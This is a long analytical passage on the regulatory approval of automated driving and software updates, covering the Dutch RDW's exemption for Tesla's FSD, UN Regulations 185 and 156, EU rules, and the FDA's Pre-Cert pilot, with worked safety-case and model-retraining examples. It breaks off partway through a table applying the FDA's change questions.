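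That reply is reasonable up to a point. Applicants argue about fees and schedules in most licensing systems, and an agency that makes more than 1,000 test runs has not simply accepted the manufacturer's word. None of these exchanges proves that RDW skipped a test the law required. The reply about updates is harder to defend. Tesla alters FSD remotely, so its process for doing so is one of the main things an approval authority needs to examine. RDW may have studied that process at other times, but the email suggests that at least one staff member was ready to take it on trust.

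Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the file is secret. Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the safety review confidential, according to Reuters. IT之家 reported that RDW said it had made its own decision to withhold the documents to protect commercial secrets, and that six other European regulators, including those of Germany, Denmark and Norway, also declined to release FSD test data. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, argued that RDW should publish its tests and analysis in the public interest.

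Tesla's argument for secrecy has some merit, since a detailed file could help its competitors. But RDW could publish crash counts, distances driven and how it designed its comparison without revealing how the software works.

### Software released since April

The approved version was 2026.3.6, and only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer could use it, according to Basenor's *FSD in Europe*, a blog run by a company that sells Tesla accessories. The ordinary procedure for revisions and extensions still applies under an exemption. RDW's explanations from April and June describe the original review and the monthly monitoring, but not which versions of FSD the agency has cleared or how it decides whether a new one needs further testing.

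Tesla has changed the system's behaviour since the approval. Claims Journal reports that drivers can set FSD to exceed the posted speed limit by a chosen margin, and that Tesla has cut the maximum from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, that lowers the top setting from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. Tesla also tightened driver monitoring. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission confirmed in December that the system needed safety-related changes before it could receive EU-wide approval.

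These changes make the system more cautious, and few people would object to them, but they mean the committee will vote on software that differs from the version RDW reviewed for 18 months. In an end-to-end model, a change meant to alter one behaviour can also affect others. The public cannot tell from RDW's explanations whether it repeated any of its test runs, or on which version, but the other member states can ask.

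### The other governments

Reuters obtained emails from regulators in the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway, as reported in Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*. In them, regulators raised concerns about FSD's tendency to speed, its safety on icy roads, and how easily drivers could defeat the features meant to stop them using a phone. Regulators were also annoyed that Tesla had publicly encouraged owners to pressure them. According to Reuters, Norway's agency told drivers who wrote to it that Tesla's statistics overstated safety compared with the data under review.

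The Nordic countries responded differently to the Dutch approval. Denmark accepted it, as did Belgium, Estonia and Lithuania, while Sweden indicated that it might oppose EU approval over speed limits. Denmark's road authority said drivers are fully responsible for keeping to the limit when they use FSD, according to Just Auto. An Estonian official gave a similar reason for accepting the system, although Estonia had its own worries about speeding.

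Making the driver responsible is a good way to assign liability, but it does little to show whether the system is safe. A driver who is legally responsible can still stop paying attention, a risk that Regulation No. 171 recognises. In March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that drivers' overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise, which had already received a European exemption, had contributed to two fatal crashes. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements", according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026).

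ETSC asked ministers not to accept the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had answered its questions in public. It wanted to know whether RDW had tested the car in other member states or at night, and how it had assessed drivers' overreliance on the system during months of normal use. It also asked whether RDW had taken account of two American investigations into FSD, one about running red lights and the other about failing to warn drivers when its cameras could not see properly. The European software differs from the American version, so it may not have those faults, but RDW's public explanations do not address them. ETSC (2026) also pointed out in its letter to ministers that Europe has no independent body to investigate crashes involving these systems.

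In September, Tesla said FSD had recorded 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas in the five European countries that then permitted it, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Figures from ordinary owners are more useful than figures from test drivers. But owners choose when to switch the system on and may take over when traffic becomes difficult, so the ratio could partly reflect easier driving. Checking this would require data matched by road type and conditions.

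In July France's transport minister said the country would not approve FSD in its current form, citing speeding among other concerns, and in September France announced its own tests. On 4 December the minister, Philippe Tabarot, said France would vote in favour. The transport ministry also asked Tesla to monitor the rollout in France more closely and give prompt attention to feedback from French drivers. France's support matters because it has a large population, whereas most of the countries that have accepted the approval are small. Those countries help Tesla reach the threshold of 15 states but contribute little towards the 65% of the population it also needs.

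By then Tesla had renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving, after criticism that "Full Self-Driving" misled people about what it could do. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee had discussed the application twice without a vote, and that officials postponed the next meeting from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December. The draft agenda for that meeting was the first to mention a possible vote. As of 5 December, the outcome was still undecided.

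### What an exemption gains, and what one review must bear

The Tesla case suggests that exemptions save less time than one might expect. Tesla was pressing to begin vehicle tests in November 2024, so a successful EU vote in December 2026 would come about 25 months later. The UN forum took a little over 27 months to raise the lane-keeping limit to 130 km/h and allow lane changes. However, Tesla got its product onto Dutch roads eight months before the EU vote, and that product handles driving far more complicated than keeping to a motorway lane.

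Those months also help regulators. Under an exemption, a few countries can try a technology while others watch, and legislators can see how people use it before they write a permanent rule. Monthly reports from tens of thousands of ordinary drivers should be better evidence than test-track results. But as long as the reports stay confidential, independent researchers cannot check them as others checked the simulated drivers in the lane-keeping regulation.

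The process is weak because it depends so much on a single authority. A manufacturer can choose which authority to approach, and it pays that authority's costs. Once the authority has granted a provisional approval, it asks the rest of Europe to adopt its conclusion, so it ends up promoting a product it is also supposed to regulate. The Reuters investigation in Claims Journal found that other regulators are relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide their votes. If RDW, the Dutch authority, made a mistake, countries that accept its approval would repeat the mistake without running a test that might reveal it.

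The need for a wider vote provided some protection, because it let governments with no part in the original review get a safety improvement from Tesla. RDW approved a system that apparently let drivers set a speed 50% above the limit, and Tesla reduced the margin after France, Germany and others objected. The small countries that accepted the provisional approval early had less bargaining power, and even France would have less after an EU-wide authorisation.

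ETSC's more fundamental objection is that the committee will be making policy for the whole continent in private. It argues that a vote on one company's product would commit the EU to promoting hands-off driving in cities, because Article 40 obliges the Commission to seek a matching change to Regulation No. 171. This is largely right, although the Commission can only propose the change. A UN amendment needs wide support, and Britain and Japan have asked for a pause in work on driver assistance rules while countries gain experience with the systems already allowed. The UN task force agreed in March to pause before starting its next phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the UN forum does not adopt the change, the EU regulation still lets the Commission extend the exemption at the Netherlands' request, and European drivers could go on using the system for years even though Regulation No. 171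 does not allow it.

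## Approving the maker's safety argument and processes

RDW had to judge Tesla's system largely on argument and evidence, because no existing test fitted it. UN Regulation No. 185 makes that kind of judgement the normal route to approval for automated driving. The UN forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026 together with Global Technical Regulation No. 26, a companion text for countries outside the 1958 agreement, such as the United States, Canada and China. Both cover systems that do all the driving within set conditions, whether or not a driver has to be ready to take over.

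In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the two texts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and in-service monitoring (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

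A large part of the reason for the change is that no laboratory can test every driving scenario. A few numbers are enough to describe a cut-in, but a scenario with ten variables, each tried at only five values, has nearly ten million combinations, and a busy junction has more than ten variables. If an authority published a few hundred combinations as the official test, manufacturers would build cars to do well on those.

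### What the manufacturer has to show

Overall, the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" and must pose no unreasonable risk. Regulation No. 157 turned the same phrase into computer models of drivers. Under proposed guidance for Regulation No. 185, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer explains how it interprets the phrase for its own vehicle. It may compare the car with a reference driver or with a list of behaviours expected of a good driver, and the authority should not assume that either approach is better.

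*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), written for clients of the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, sets out the main duties. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the processes by which it finds hazards, reduces them and checks whether the remedy worked, from design until the last car is out of service. The authority audits these processes. They also cover suppliers, so if a camera maker changes its firmware, the manufacturer must find out, judge whether the change affects the driving and record its decision. An auditor can pick a past change and ask to see the records of how it was handled.

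Under the proposed guidance for such an audit, the authority would verify that the company's safety policy covers its principles, the risks inherent in the work, who is responsible for what, evidence of commitment, and how staff are involved in a culture of safety. One suggested edit, whose stated purpose was to streamline the text, would delete a line about developing and maintaining competence through structured training and instead have auditors check that training plans exist and are kept up to date. Auditors can verify a training plan much more easily than competence, but they would learn much less from it about whether staff can do their jobs.

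Unlike the management system, which concerns the organisation, the safety case concerns the vehicle. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), an engineering firm's proposal for approving low-speed automated vehicles, requires the safety case to define the vehicle and how it will operate, and to include the safety analysis, test results and evidence about the management system. It must also explain why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Without that argument, the authority could not tell what evidence was missing.

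The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, none of which is enough alone (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*). Simulation can cover the most situations, but it is the easiest to get wrong. For example, leaving glare out of a simulated camera can make a car seem safer at sunset than it is. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulator is credible, typically by running the same manoeuvre on a track and in simulation and comparing the results. Under the EU's earlier regulation on automated driving, authorities assess what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how well trained its users are, and whether it suits the conditions in which the car will drive.

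The authority also runs its own tests, which the UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) calls confirmatory testing. A few dozen runs can reveal that a car behaves differently from the one described in the maker's file, but they can't establish that it is safe in general.

The manufacturer's duties continue after approval. A recorder in the car stores data about the automated driving. Under the proposed guidance, anyone entitled to the data should be able to retrieve it through an interface that follows a public standard, and the car's display should show when the system was switched on and off. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside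 the operational design domain, the conditions for which the system was designed. The vehicle must also support remote termination, which disables the automated driving until someone with authority restores it.

None of this has yet led to an approval. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and it cannot enter into force before the six-month period for objections ends at the end of January 2027.

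### A safety case for one claim

Real safety cases run to thousands of pages, but an invented example shows their structure. Suppose a system drives on motorways at up to 100 km/h, and its maker has to deal with the risk of a broken-down car in the lane.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On a wet motorway, at up to 100 km/h, the car stops before it hits a stationary vehicle in its lane. |
| Argument | The car detects the vehicle from further away than the distance it needs to stop. |
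| Evidence | In 60 track runs, the sensors detected a stationary car at 120 m or more. In wet braking tests, the car slowed by at least 4 m/s². |
| Assumptions | The software starts braking within 0.5 seconds of detection. Nothing hides the stationary vehicle until the car is closer than 120 m. |

At 100 km/h the car covers 27.8 m every second. It travels 13.9 m in the half second before braking starts, and then needs about 96 m to stop (v²/2a = 27.8² / 8). The total is 110 m, which leaves a margin of about 10 m.

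An examiner can challenge this argument on several points. Sixty runs without a failure only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 5%, which is far too high for a motorway. The maker would need to add evidence from simulation and then justify relying on the simulator. The second assumption is also optimistic. If a lorry in front swerves at the last moment, the stationary car may come into view only 60 m away, and the safety case needs a separate claim for that. Writing the assumption down at least lets the examiner find and check it.

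Now suppose owners complain that the car brakes for shadows. The engineers release an update that makes the car wait another half second before braking, to confirm that the obstacle is real. The car then travels 27.8 m before it starts to slow and needs 124 m in total to stop. It would hit the broken-down car at about 21 km/h.

All the evidence in the table is still true. The sensors still detect the car at 120 m, and the brakes are as good as before. An authority that repeated both tests would find nothing wrong, because the update broke an assumption that neither test measures. The update may have made the car safer overall, since a car that brakes for shadows risks being hit from behind. To find out, someone has to trace which claims depend on the delay and recheck each one. That is much easier if the maker has kept the safety case up to date since approval.

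End-to-end systems make this harder. The argument in the example depends on a distinct moment of detection, which engineers can measure separately from braking. A single large model may have no such moment. Its maker would have to argue from the car's behaviour alone, and so would need far more test data to support the same claim. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group first identify the issues such systems raise, then consider whether the systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text. So the regulation will probably take effect before its drafters have decided how to treat the kind of software Tesla already sells.

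### Modified systems and learning in service

Manufacturers must have processes for handling software updates, and the usual procedure for revising or extending an approval still applies. It is harder to decide how large a change must be before the authority has to review the system again. In May 2026 the drafting group put "system updates and thresholds" on a list of work for later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A successor group was due to hold its first meeting in The Hague in December.

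Years earlier, the delegates had settled their view on systems that retrain themselves while in use. In 2022 the UN working party held that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval was subject to approval, according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The carmakers' association OICA supported this in a discussion of online learning. The next year, OICA and CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, presented the industry's position. A delegate from the International Telecommunication Union praised it for describing a sound practice, in which developers test the software, freeze it and then deploy it, according to the record of *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023).

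The draft for automated driving contained a statement on artificial intelligence, and in December 2025 the same two associations, CLEPA and OICA, submitted *ADS* (2025), numbered ADS-17-14, to clarify it. Sandhu and colleagues describe the adopted framework's position under the heading "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but they report only that the framework "assumes" the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time, which is weaker than a prohibition.

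The difference between a ban and an assumption matters more legally than technically. Under a ban, an authority could refuse a car simply for having such a function. Under an assumption, it would have to argue that the safety case describes software the car will soon stop running, so the evidence no longer applies. Either way, a manufacturer could not expect an approval to cover a car that changes its own driving software.

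### Who may refuse, and on what grounds

The authority that receives the application has the most power. It can refuse approval if the management system fails the audit, if the safety argument does not support the claim, if the simulator is not credible, or if its own tests contradict the manufacturer's documentation. Most of these grounds require judgement, so a manufacturer that disagrees with a refusal cannot cite a formula to contest it.

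Countries other than the one that granted the approval have much less power to challenge the safety argument. A country can decline to apply Regulation No. 185, but once it applies the regulation, mutual recognition prevents it from rejecting an approval because its own experts find the argument weak. If approval rested on a fixed test, the country could buy the car, repeat the test and show that the car failed. To challenge a safety case, it would need to see the file and then persuade the authority that had already accepted it.

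Paragraph 17 of the regulation covers the competence authorities must have. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether it also applied to authorities that merely receive approvals, and the United Kingdom replied that it applied only to those that grant them. That spares small countries from hiring specialists they would rarely use. It also means many of the governments admitting these cars may have nobody able to assess the maker's safety argument. The drafting group has put mutual recognition on its list of later work.

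Governments keep more control over where and how an approved car may drive. Britain will require a separate authorisation, for which the transport secretary must find that the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), which consults on the principles for that decision, favours the same "careful and competent" standard, partly because a stricter one would delay deployment.

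No regulator in the United States grants or refuses approvals. Countries in the parallel 1998 agreement are expected to start adopting all or part of a global technical regulation, or to explain in writing why they cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026). NHTSA is preparing new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and management systems, and is taking comments until July 2027. China told the UN working party that its national rule would build on the global text and add more detailed provisions.

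### The European Union's earlier version

The EU had already tried this approach on a smaller scale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that drive with no human supervision. The original version covered only three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and parking in a designated car park. An amended version dates from 24 March 2026. Regulation No. 185 has a wider scope and also covers cars whose driver must stand by to take over.

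The 2022 text keeps performance requirements and tests but also requires documentation from the manufacturer, because the systems are too complex to assess by tests alone. The documentation covers ordinary traffic, critical situations such as heavy rain or a camera blinded by low sun, and equipment failures. It includes the manufacturer's signed-off position that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, and the reasoning behind it. The manufacturer also defines an identifier for the software relevant to the approval.

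The two regulations use different benchmarks for safety. The EU text defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. That comparison includes drivers who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi slightly safer than the ordinary taxis around it could meet the EU definition and still fall short of a competent and careful driver. Compliance with the EU definition would also be much easier to prove, because crash statistics exist for ordinary traffic but not for careful drivers alone.

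An approval under the EU text also leaves member states free to regulate how the vehicles operate on their roads. These states don't have to set aside any area or route for the vehicles, so a manufacturer can hold a valid approval and have nowhere to run them.

Authorities needed help to apply the regulation consistently. The Commission began drafting an interpretation in 2022 and published it at the start of 2024. A first addendum, published in early 2025, covers safety management systems and remote management. A second, from the European Commission (2025), covers the tests authorities should carry out and the description of operating conditions. Authorities had worked for about three years without common guidance on these basic matters.

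### The FDA's attempt to certify the company

The UN and EU texts require the company and the product to be assessed together. In its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, announced in July 2017, the FDA tried to replace much of the product assessment with an assessment of the company. Software companies revise their products every few weeks, and the agency hoped it could check each product less if the firm had a good record of building and monitoring software.

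More than 100 companies showed interest, and in September 2017 the FDA picked nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They ranged from some of the world's largest companies to Tidepool, a small non-profit that makes software for people with diabetes.

In the design the agency published in January 2019, a company would first undergo an "excellence appraisal" of its record on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and what the FDA called a proactive culture. The result and the product's risk would together determine how much review the product needed. An appraised company could sell some lower-risk software without review and would get a shorter review for the rest. It would then share data on how the software performed in use.

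The FDA planned to test the idea first on applications it had already decided, to see whether the shorter review would have given it enough evidence to decide. It also tried the idea on pending applications, including one for Somryst, Pear's app-based treatment for insomnia. Somryst went through the pilot and an ordinary 510(k) review at the same time, and the FDA cleared it in March 2020.

The main obstacle was American device law, which makes authorisation depend on evidence about the device and has no category for a trustworthy manufacturer. In October 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith asked the FDA what authority it had for the programme. The agency responded by running the pilot through De Novo review.

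That did not work well, partly because De Novo suits only some products, so the FDA could not try the method on a broad sample. The agency also could not stop companies it had not appraised from using a pilot device as the point of comparison for their own devices. Those companies could have benefited from the lighter treatment that others had earned.

The FDA's final report, published in September 2022, concluded that fast-changing software could benefit from a new method of regulation, but that Congress would have to change the law first. In December 2022, Congress gave explicit legal backing to predetermined change control plans, under which the FDA still assesses the product itself. Congress has not created a scheme for certifying companies.

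The pilot's legal failure is weak evidence about whether the idea was sound. The pilot produced no evidence that companies with good appraisals go on to make safer software, and with nine volunteers it could hardly have done so. An assessment of a company's culture and staff also loses its value quickly when the staff leave, unlike a test result for a finished product. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, little more than half a year after the pilot ended.

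### Can an authority rely on the maker's argument?

Critics of safety cases object first that the manufacturer chooses the evidence, since it selects the scenarios, builds the simulator and decides what to compare the car with. Tesla's European dashboard includes counts of honking, which shows that a manufacturer can choose measures that have little to do with safety without fabricating any numbers. Confirmatory tests help only partly, because a short series of runs will usually miss a rare event that the manufacturer left out. Authorities would be better protected if they brought their own scenarios. In September 2026 the UN working party set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios. If that leads to a shared collection, an authority could test one company's car in situations that another company's car had failed to handle.

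Lack of expertise is harder to fix. To find the flaw in the braking example, an examiner has to know that an update might lengthen the delay and ask about it. The people best able to do that tend to work for the manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a new series of UN workshops, which first met on 15 October 2026, will let authorities and industry compare their practical experience of the two regulations. The workshops should make authorities more consistent, but that will help little if they all miss the same flaw.

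The standard is also vague. In British research commissioned by the Department for Transport, participants often found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the phrase and 39% opposed it, and many asked what it meant for a machine. Road data does not settle whether a vehicle meets the standard. The department cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. That is strong evidence that the vehicles are safer than an average driver, but weaker evidence that they are safer than one who is always sober and attentive.

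Regulators have not even fully settled who counts as being at risk. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other non-human minds, proposed including animals among the "other road users" that a car must respond to. Some delegates wondered whether that would include insects, and the group postponed the decision. The text already lists animal behaviour among the things a system may encounter, so a maker has to consider a deer in the road, but it is undecided whether the maker must also consider the deer's safety.

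Magnus Eriksson of Lund University makes a broader criticism in *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), arguing that the EU regulation never resolves the uncertainty about these vehicles before approval. It restricts where they may drive, judges their overall behaviour in chosen scenarios, and leaves the rest to monitoring on public roads. Eriksson argues that this makes the public subjects in an experiment that doesn't end. Part of the difficulty, in this account, is that some behaviour emerges only when a car interacts with an open environment, so engineers could not fully verify the software in a laboratory even if they could read every line of it.

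Eriksson's description is accurate, but it applies at least as much to fixed tests. After a car passed a hundred track tests, its behavior on the road would be just as uncertain, and its certificate would make that uncertainty harder to see. A safety case at least requires the maker to write down its assumptions, and the reporting duties give the authority a chance to find out when one is false. That is a good enough reason to prefer safety cases to fixed tests for cars on open roads.

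Fixed tests are still worth keeping where they work, as they do for cut-ins. The EU's 2022 text, which requires the documentation in addition to tests, has the better balance on paper. An authority applying Regulation No. 185 could come close to that balance by running the same published confirmatory tests on every car, along with others it does not publish.

Outside scrutiny is harder to replace. The numbers behind Regulation No. 157's simulated driver were public, but under Regulation No. 185 the equivalent numbers will be in the manufacturer's file. The public may see little of that file, as with RDW's file on Tesla. Publishing the claims and assumptions, but not the software or raw data, would let outsiders look for assumptions that an examiner missed while revealing few trade secrets.

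## Deciding which updates need a new approval

A small software update can undermine the case for an approval, as the extra half-second of delay did in the broken-down car example. Authorities cannot re-examine every release, so somebody has to decide which updates need their attention. Under UN Regulation No. 156, car manufacturers decide, and an authority audits how they do it. Medical device law also leaves the first decision to the manufacturer.

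The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, the same day as the lane-keeping rule. The EU has required it for new vehicle types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's approval authority, VCA. The requirement began two years earlier for types whose makers use updates to change approved characteristics after registration. VCA's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) gives 1 June 2026 as Great Britain's first mandatory date for new types.

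### What the authority certifies

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) provides for two certifications. One covers the maker's software update management system, which is its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. This certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate, and the maker must report any change that affects it. VCA describes its assessment of the maker's system as an audit that includes interviews with staff.

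The other is a type approval for the vehicle. The authority or its laboratory tests a car to confirm that the maker has built in the protections it documented, such as safeguards against tampered updates.

Existing vehicle approvals remain valid if the process certificate expires. But a maker needs both a valid approval and a valid management system before it sends its first update, according to the *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), in which the Indian testing centre ICAT reproduces the UN working group's guidance.

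Neither certification covers the content of any particular update. An authority might audit a company in January and never see the dozen updates it sends by December, so it has to rely mostly on the company's process.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a carmaker wants to raise the top speed of its lane-keeping system from 60 to 80 km/h in cars it has already sold, and their sensors are good enough for the higher speed.

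Its engineers first list the systems that the update could affect, which here would include the brakes, the steering and the data recorder. They have to look for links between functions as well as between pieces of software, and ICAT includes effects on safety, cybersecurity, theft protection, energy efficiency and environmental behaviour. According to the guidance, no such process will find every interaction.

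The maker then judges whether the update changes anything an authority approved. It checks whether the update alters a parameter that the authority used to define or approve a system, and whether it adds, alters or switches on a function that was absent or disabled at approval. The maker must also consider whether entries in the approval file need changing, whether the old test results still cover the modified car, and whether any change to the car's functions affects its approval. In this case the answers are easy because the file gives a maximum of 60 km/h and the laboratory never tested the system above that speed.

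The maker must record its assessment of every update, whatever it concludes. It must document the update's purpose, the systems affected, which of them are type approved, whether they still meet their requirements and whether it asked for an approval. It must also confirm in the record that the update passed verification and validation.

Because this update changes an approved characteristic, the maker applies for an extension or a new approval for the lane-keeping system. If the update had fixed a bug without affecting any approval, the maker could have sent it to every car without contacting the authority.

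Once the authority has agreed, the maker assigns a new RXSWIN, which identifies the approved software relevant to a given regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so lane-keeping software has an R157SWIN and steering software an R79SWIN. For each identifier, the maker keeps a register of the software versions it covers, with a checksum or hash for each version. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the diagnostic port that garages use. If the maker doesn't store the RXSWIN in the car, it must declare the software versions to the authority and make those readable instead.

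Next the maker identifies the cars to update and checks that the update is compatible with each car's last known hardware and software. It must be able to tell the owner what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take. The car must have enough power to finish the installation or recover from a failure. If updating while the car is being driven might be unsafe, the maker must ensure nobody can drive it during the installation. After a failed or interrupted update, the car must either restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

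National registration law can still hinder updates, because a car's registration may describe the car as it was when sold. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed harmonising national laws among the steps needed before makers could send approval-relevant updates to registered cars. The UN guidance leaves registration to each country.

### New rules for cars already on the road

The original regulation treated the RXSWIN as optional. In November 2025 the UN forum adopted a new version, the 01 series of amendments, by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. *UN R156* also summarises one interpretation of the new version, under which a maker updating registered cars must have an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses in the process, unless it plans no updates for that system. A 2024 draft would have gone further by letting countries phase out first registrations of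 cars without an RXSWIN by 2028 (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024)). The process certificate must also name the version of the regulation it covers, because a maker may have to change its management system to meet the new version.

The forum adopted common provisions on software identification at the same meeting, but its working groups still have to write them into each vehicle regulation, and the forum has set no deadline. France has pressed the groups to hurry. OICA, the carmakers' association, doubted in February 2026 that adding the provisions to each regulation would achieve much and warned of circular references between the regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026).

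A proposal now before the working party would make the change in 13 regulations, including those on braking, steering, lane keeping and driver assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), it also deals with two problems that arise as cars age.

The first is that new cars come to differ from those already on the road. A maker may fit a better camera in 2027, or a stricter rule may apply to cars built from that year, while the 2024 cars keep the old camera and remain under the old rule. The proposal would let the maker apply for separate software approvals for registered cars and new ones, and authorities would avoid repeating tests where possible.

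The second is that cars stay in use long after production ends. Under the proposal, a maker that obtained further extensions for registered cars would not count as having definitively ended production, so it could keep updating the approval.

The working party discussed the proposal in September 2026 but has not decided on it, and asked for a set of amendments to be circulated formally at its next session. Another paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, would also apply the identifier provisions to earlier versions of several regulations, which would help with cars approved under those versions. It would drop a proposed requirement that lane-keeping and driver assistance systems comply with the new version of Regulation No. 156.

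Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can see the maker's register, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. Access matters because other countries have to accept the approval. An inspector in Lisbon can read the identifier on a car approved in Germany, but can't tell which software versions it permits without the register.

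Governments also disagree about whose audits to trust. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a maker's management system and another had approved the vehicle, which complicated both assessment and enforcement. It proposed that the same authority do both. The United Kingdom submitted a paper objecting that a management system covers the whole company, and that the change would have large consequences for makers that use several authorities (GlobalAutoRegs). In September 2025 several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of management system certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). The vehicle approvals they must accept nevertheless depend on the audits behind those certificates.

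### The medical tests

In the United States, the maker of a device cleared through the 510(k) route needs a new clearance before making a major change to the device's intended use or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently.

The FDA issued separate guidance on software changes in 2017, built around a short series of questions. If a change only strengthens cybersecurity, or only returns the device to the specification the FDA last cleared, the maker generally doesn't need a new submission. Otherwise, the maker has to consider the risk of serious harm and the effect on clinical performance. The maker compares the new software with the last version the FDA cleared, which may be several releases old.

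A maker that decides against a new submission writes down its reasons and keeps them on file. FDA inspectors can read them later, but the agency doesn't see them before release. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) notes in a summary of the US test that security patches and routine maintenance may not need a new 510(k), but new algorithms and changes to clinical performance generally do.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sets a lower threshold on paper. If a change "could affect the safety and performance of the device", the maker needs approval from the notified body that certified the device's technical documentation. The text, as quoted by OpenRegulatory, does not require the effect to be significant. The maker informs the notified body, which decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Similarly, a maker in Britain assesses each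 update itself but cannot release a significant one until its approved body agrees, according to the NHS's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment*.

The best-known EU guidance on significant changes is MDCG 2020-3, from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of member states' experts. It covers only older devices that still hold certificates under the directives the current regulation replaced. Those devices can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, provided their makers don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. A device changed in this way loses its transitional status and needs a certificate under the current regulation.

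Under the 2020 text, significant software changes include a changed algorithm, a modified architecture or a new diagnostic feature, but generally not a security patch or the correction of a harmless error. The group revised the guidance in May 2023, after the EU had extended the transition. The guidance doesn't apply to a new AI device certified under the current regulation, though a maker might still use its categories.

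### A retrained model in both systems

An update might replace only the parameters of a detection model and leave the program code, screen and hardware unchanged. The model could be one that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency braking system, or a similar one that marks possible nodules on lung scans for a radiologist to check.

Suppose the maker tests each model on 400 examples and gets the same results in both fields. The car's hard cases are people pushing bicycles, and the scanner's are faint nodules.

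| Test examples | Old model finds | New model finds |
|---|---|---|
| 360 ordinary cases | 326 (91%) | 342 (95%) |
| 40 hard cases | 34 (85%) | 30 (75%) |
| All 400 | 360 (90%) | 372 (93%) |

The new model is better overall and may be worse on the hard cases, but forty examples are too few to be sure. Even if the new model had lost four cases and gained none, a standard two-sided test would put the chance of a result at least that lopsided at one in eight if the two models were equally good on these cases.

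For the car, this is clearly a software update. The UN regulation defines software as data as well as instructions, so new parameters count even when the code has not changed. The approval file needs changing if it identifies the model version or gives the model's detection rate, but not if it only describes a camera that detects pedestrians.

The maker must then decide whether the old test results still cover the car. It could repeat the official braking tests with a pedestrian dummy, and the new model would probably pass. But those tests don't include a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, so passing wouldn't show anything about how the model handles the hard cases. One engineer could reasonably conclude that the approval is unaffected, while another could argue that results from the old model are no evidence about the new one. If the maker accepts the first view, it records its reasons and sends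 the update without telling the authority.

The nodule detector has to go through the FDA's questions.

| Question in the 2017 guidance, paraphrased | Answer for the retrained detector |
|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? | No. |
| Does it only restore the specification last cleared? | No. The maker wanted better detection. |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not adequately control? | Arguable. The old model missed nodules too, but the new one may miss more faint ones. |
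| Does it create, alter or require a control on such a risk? | Perhaps, if the maker decides to warn radiologists about faint nodules. |
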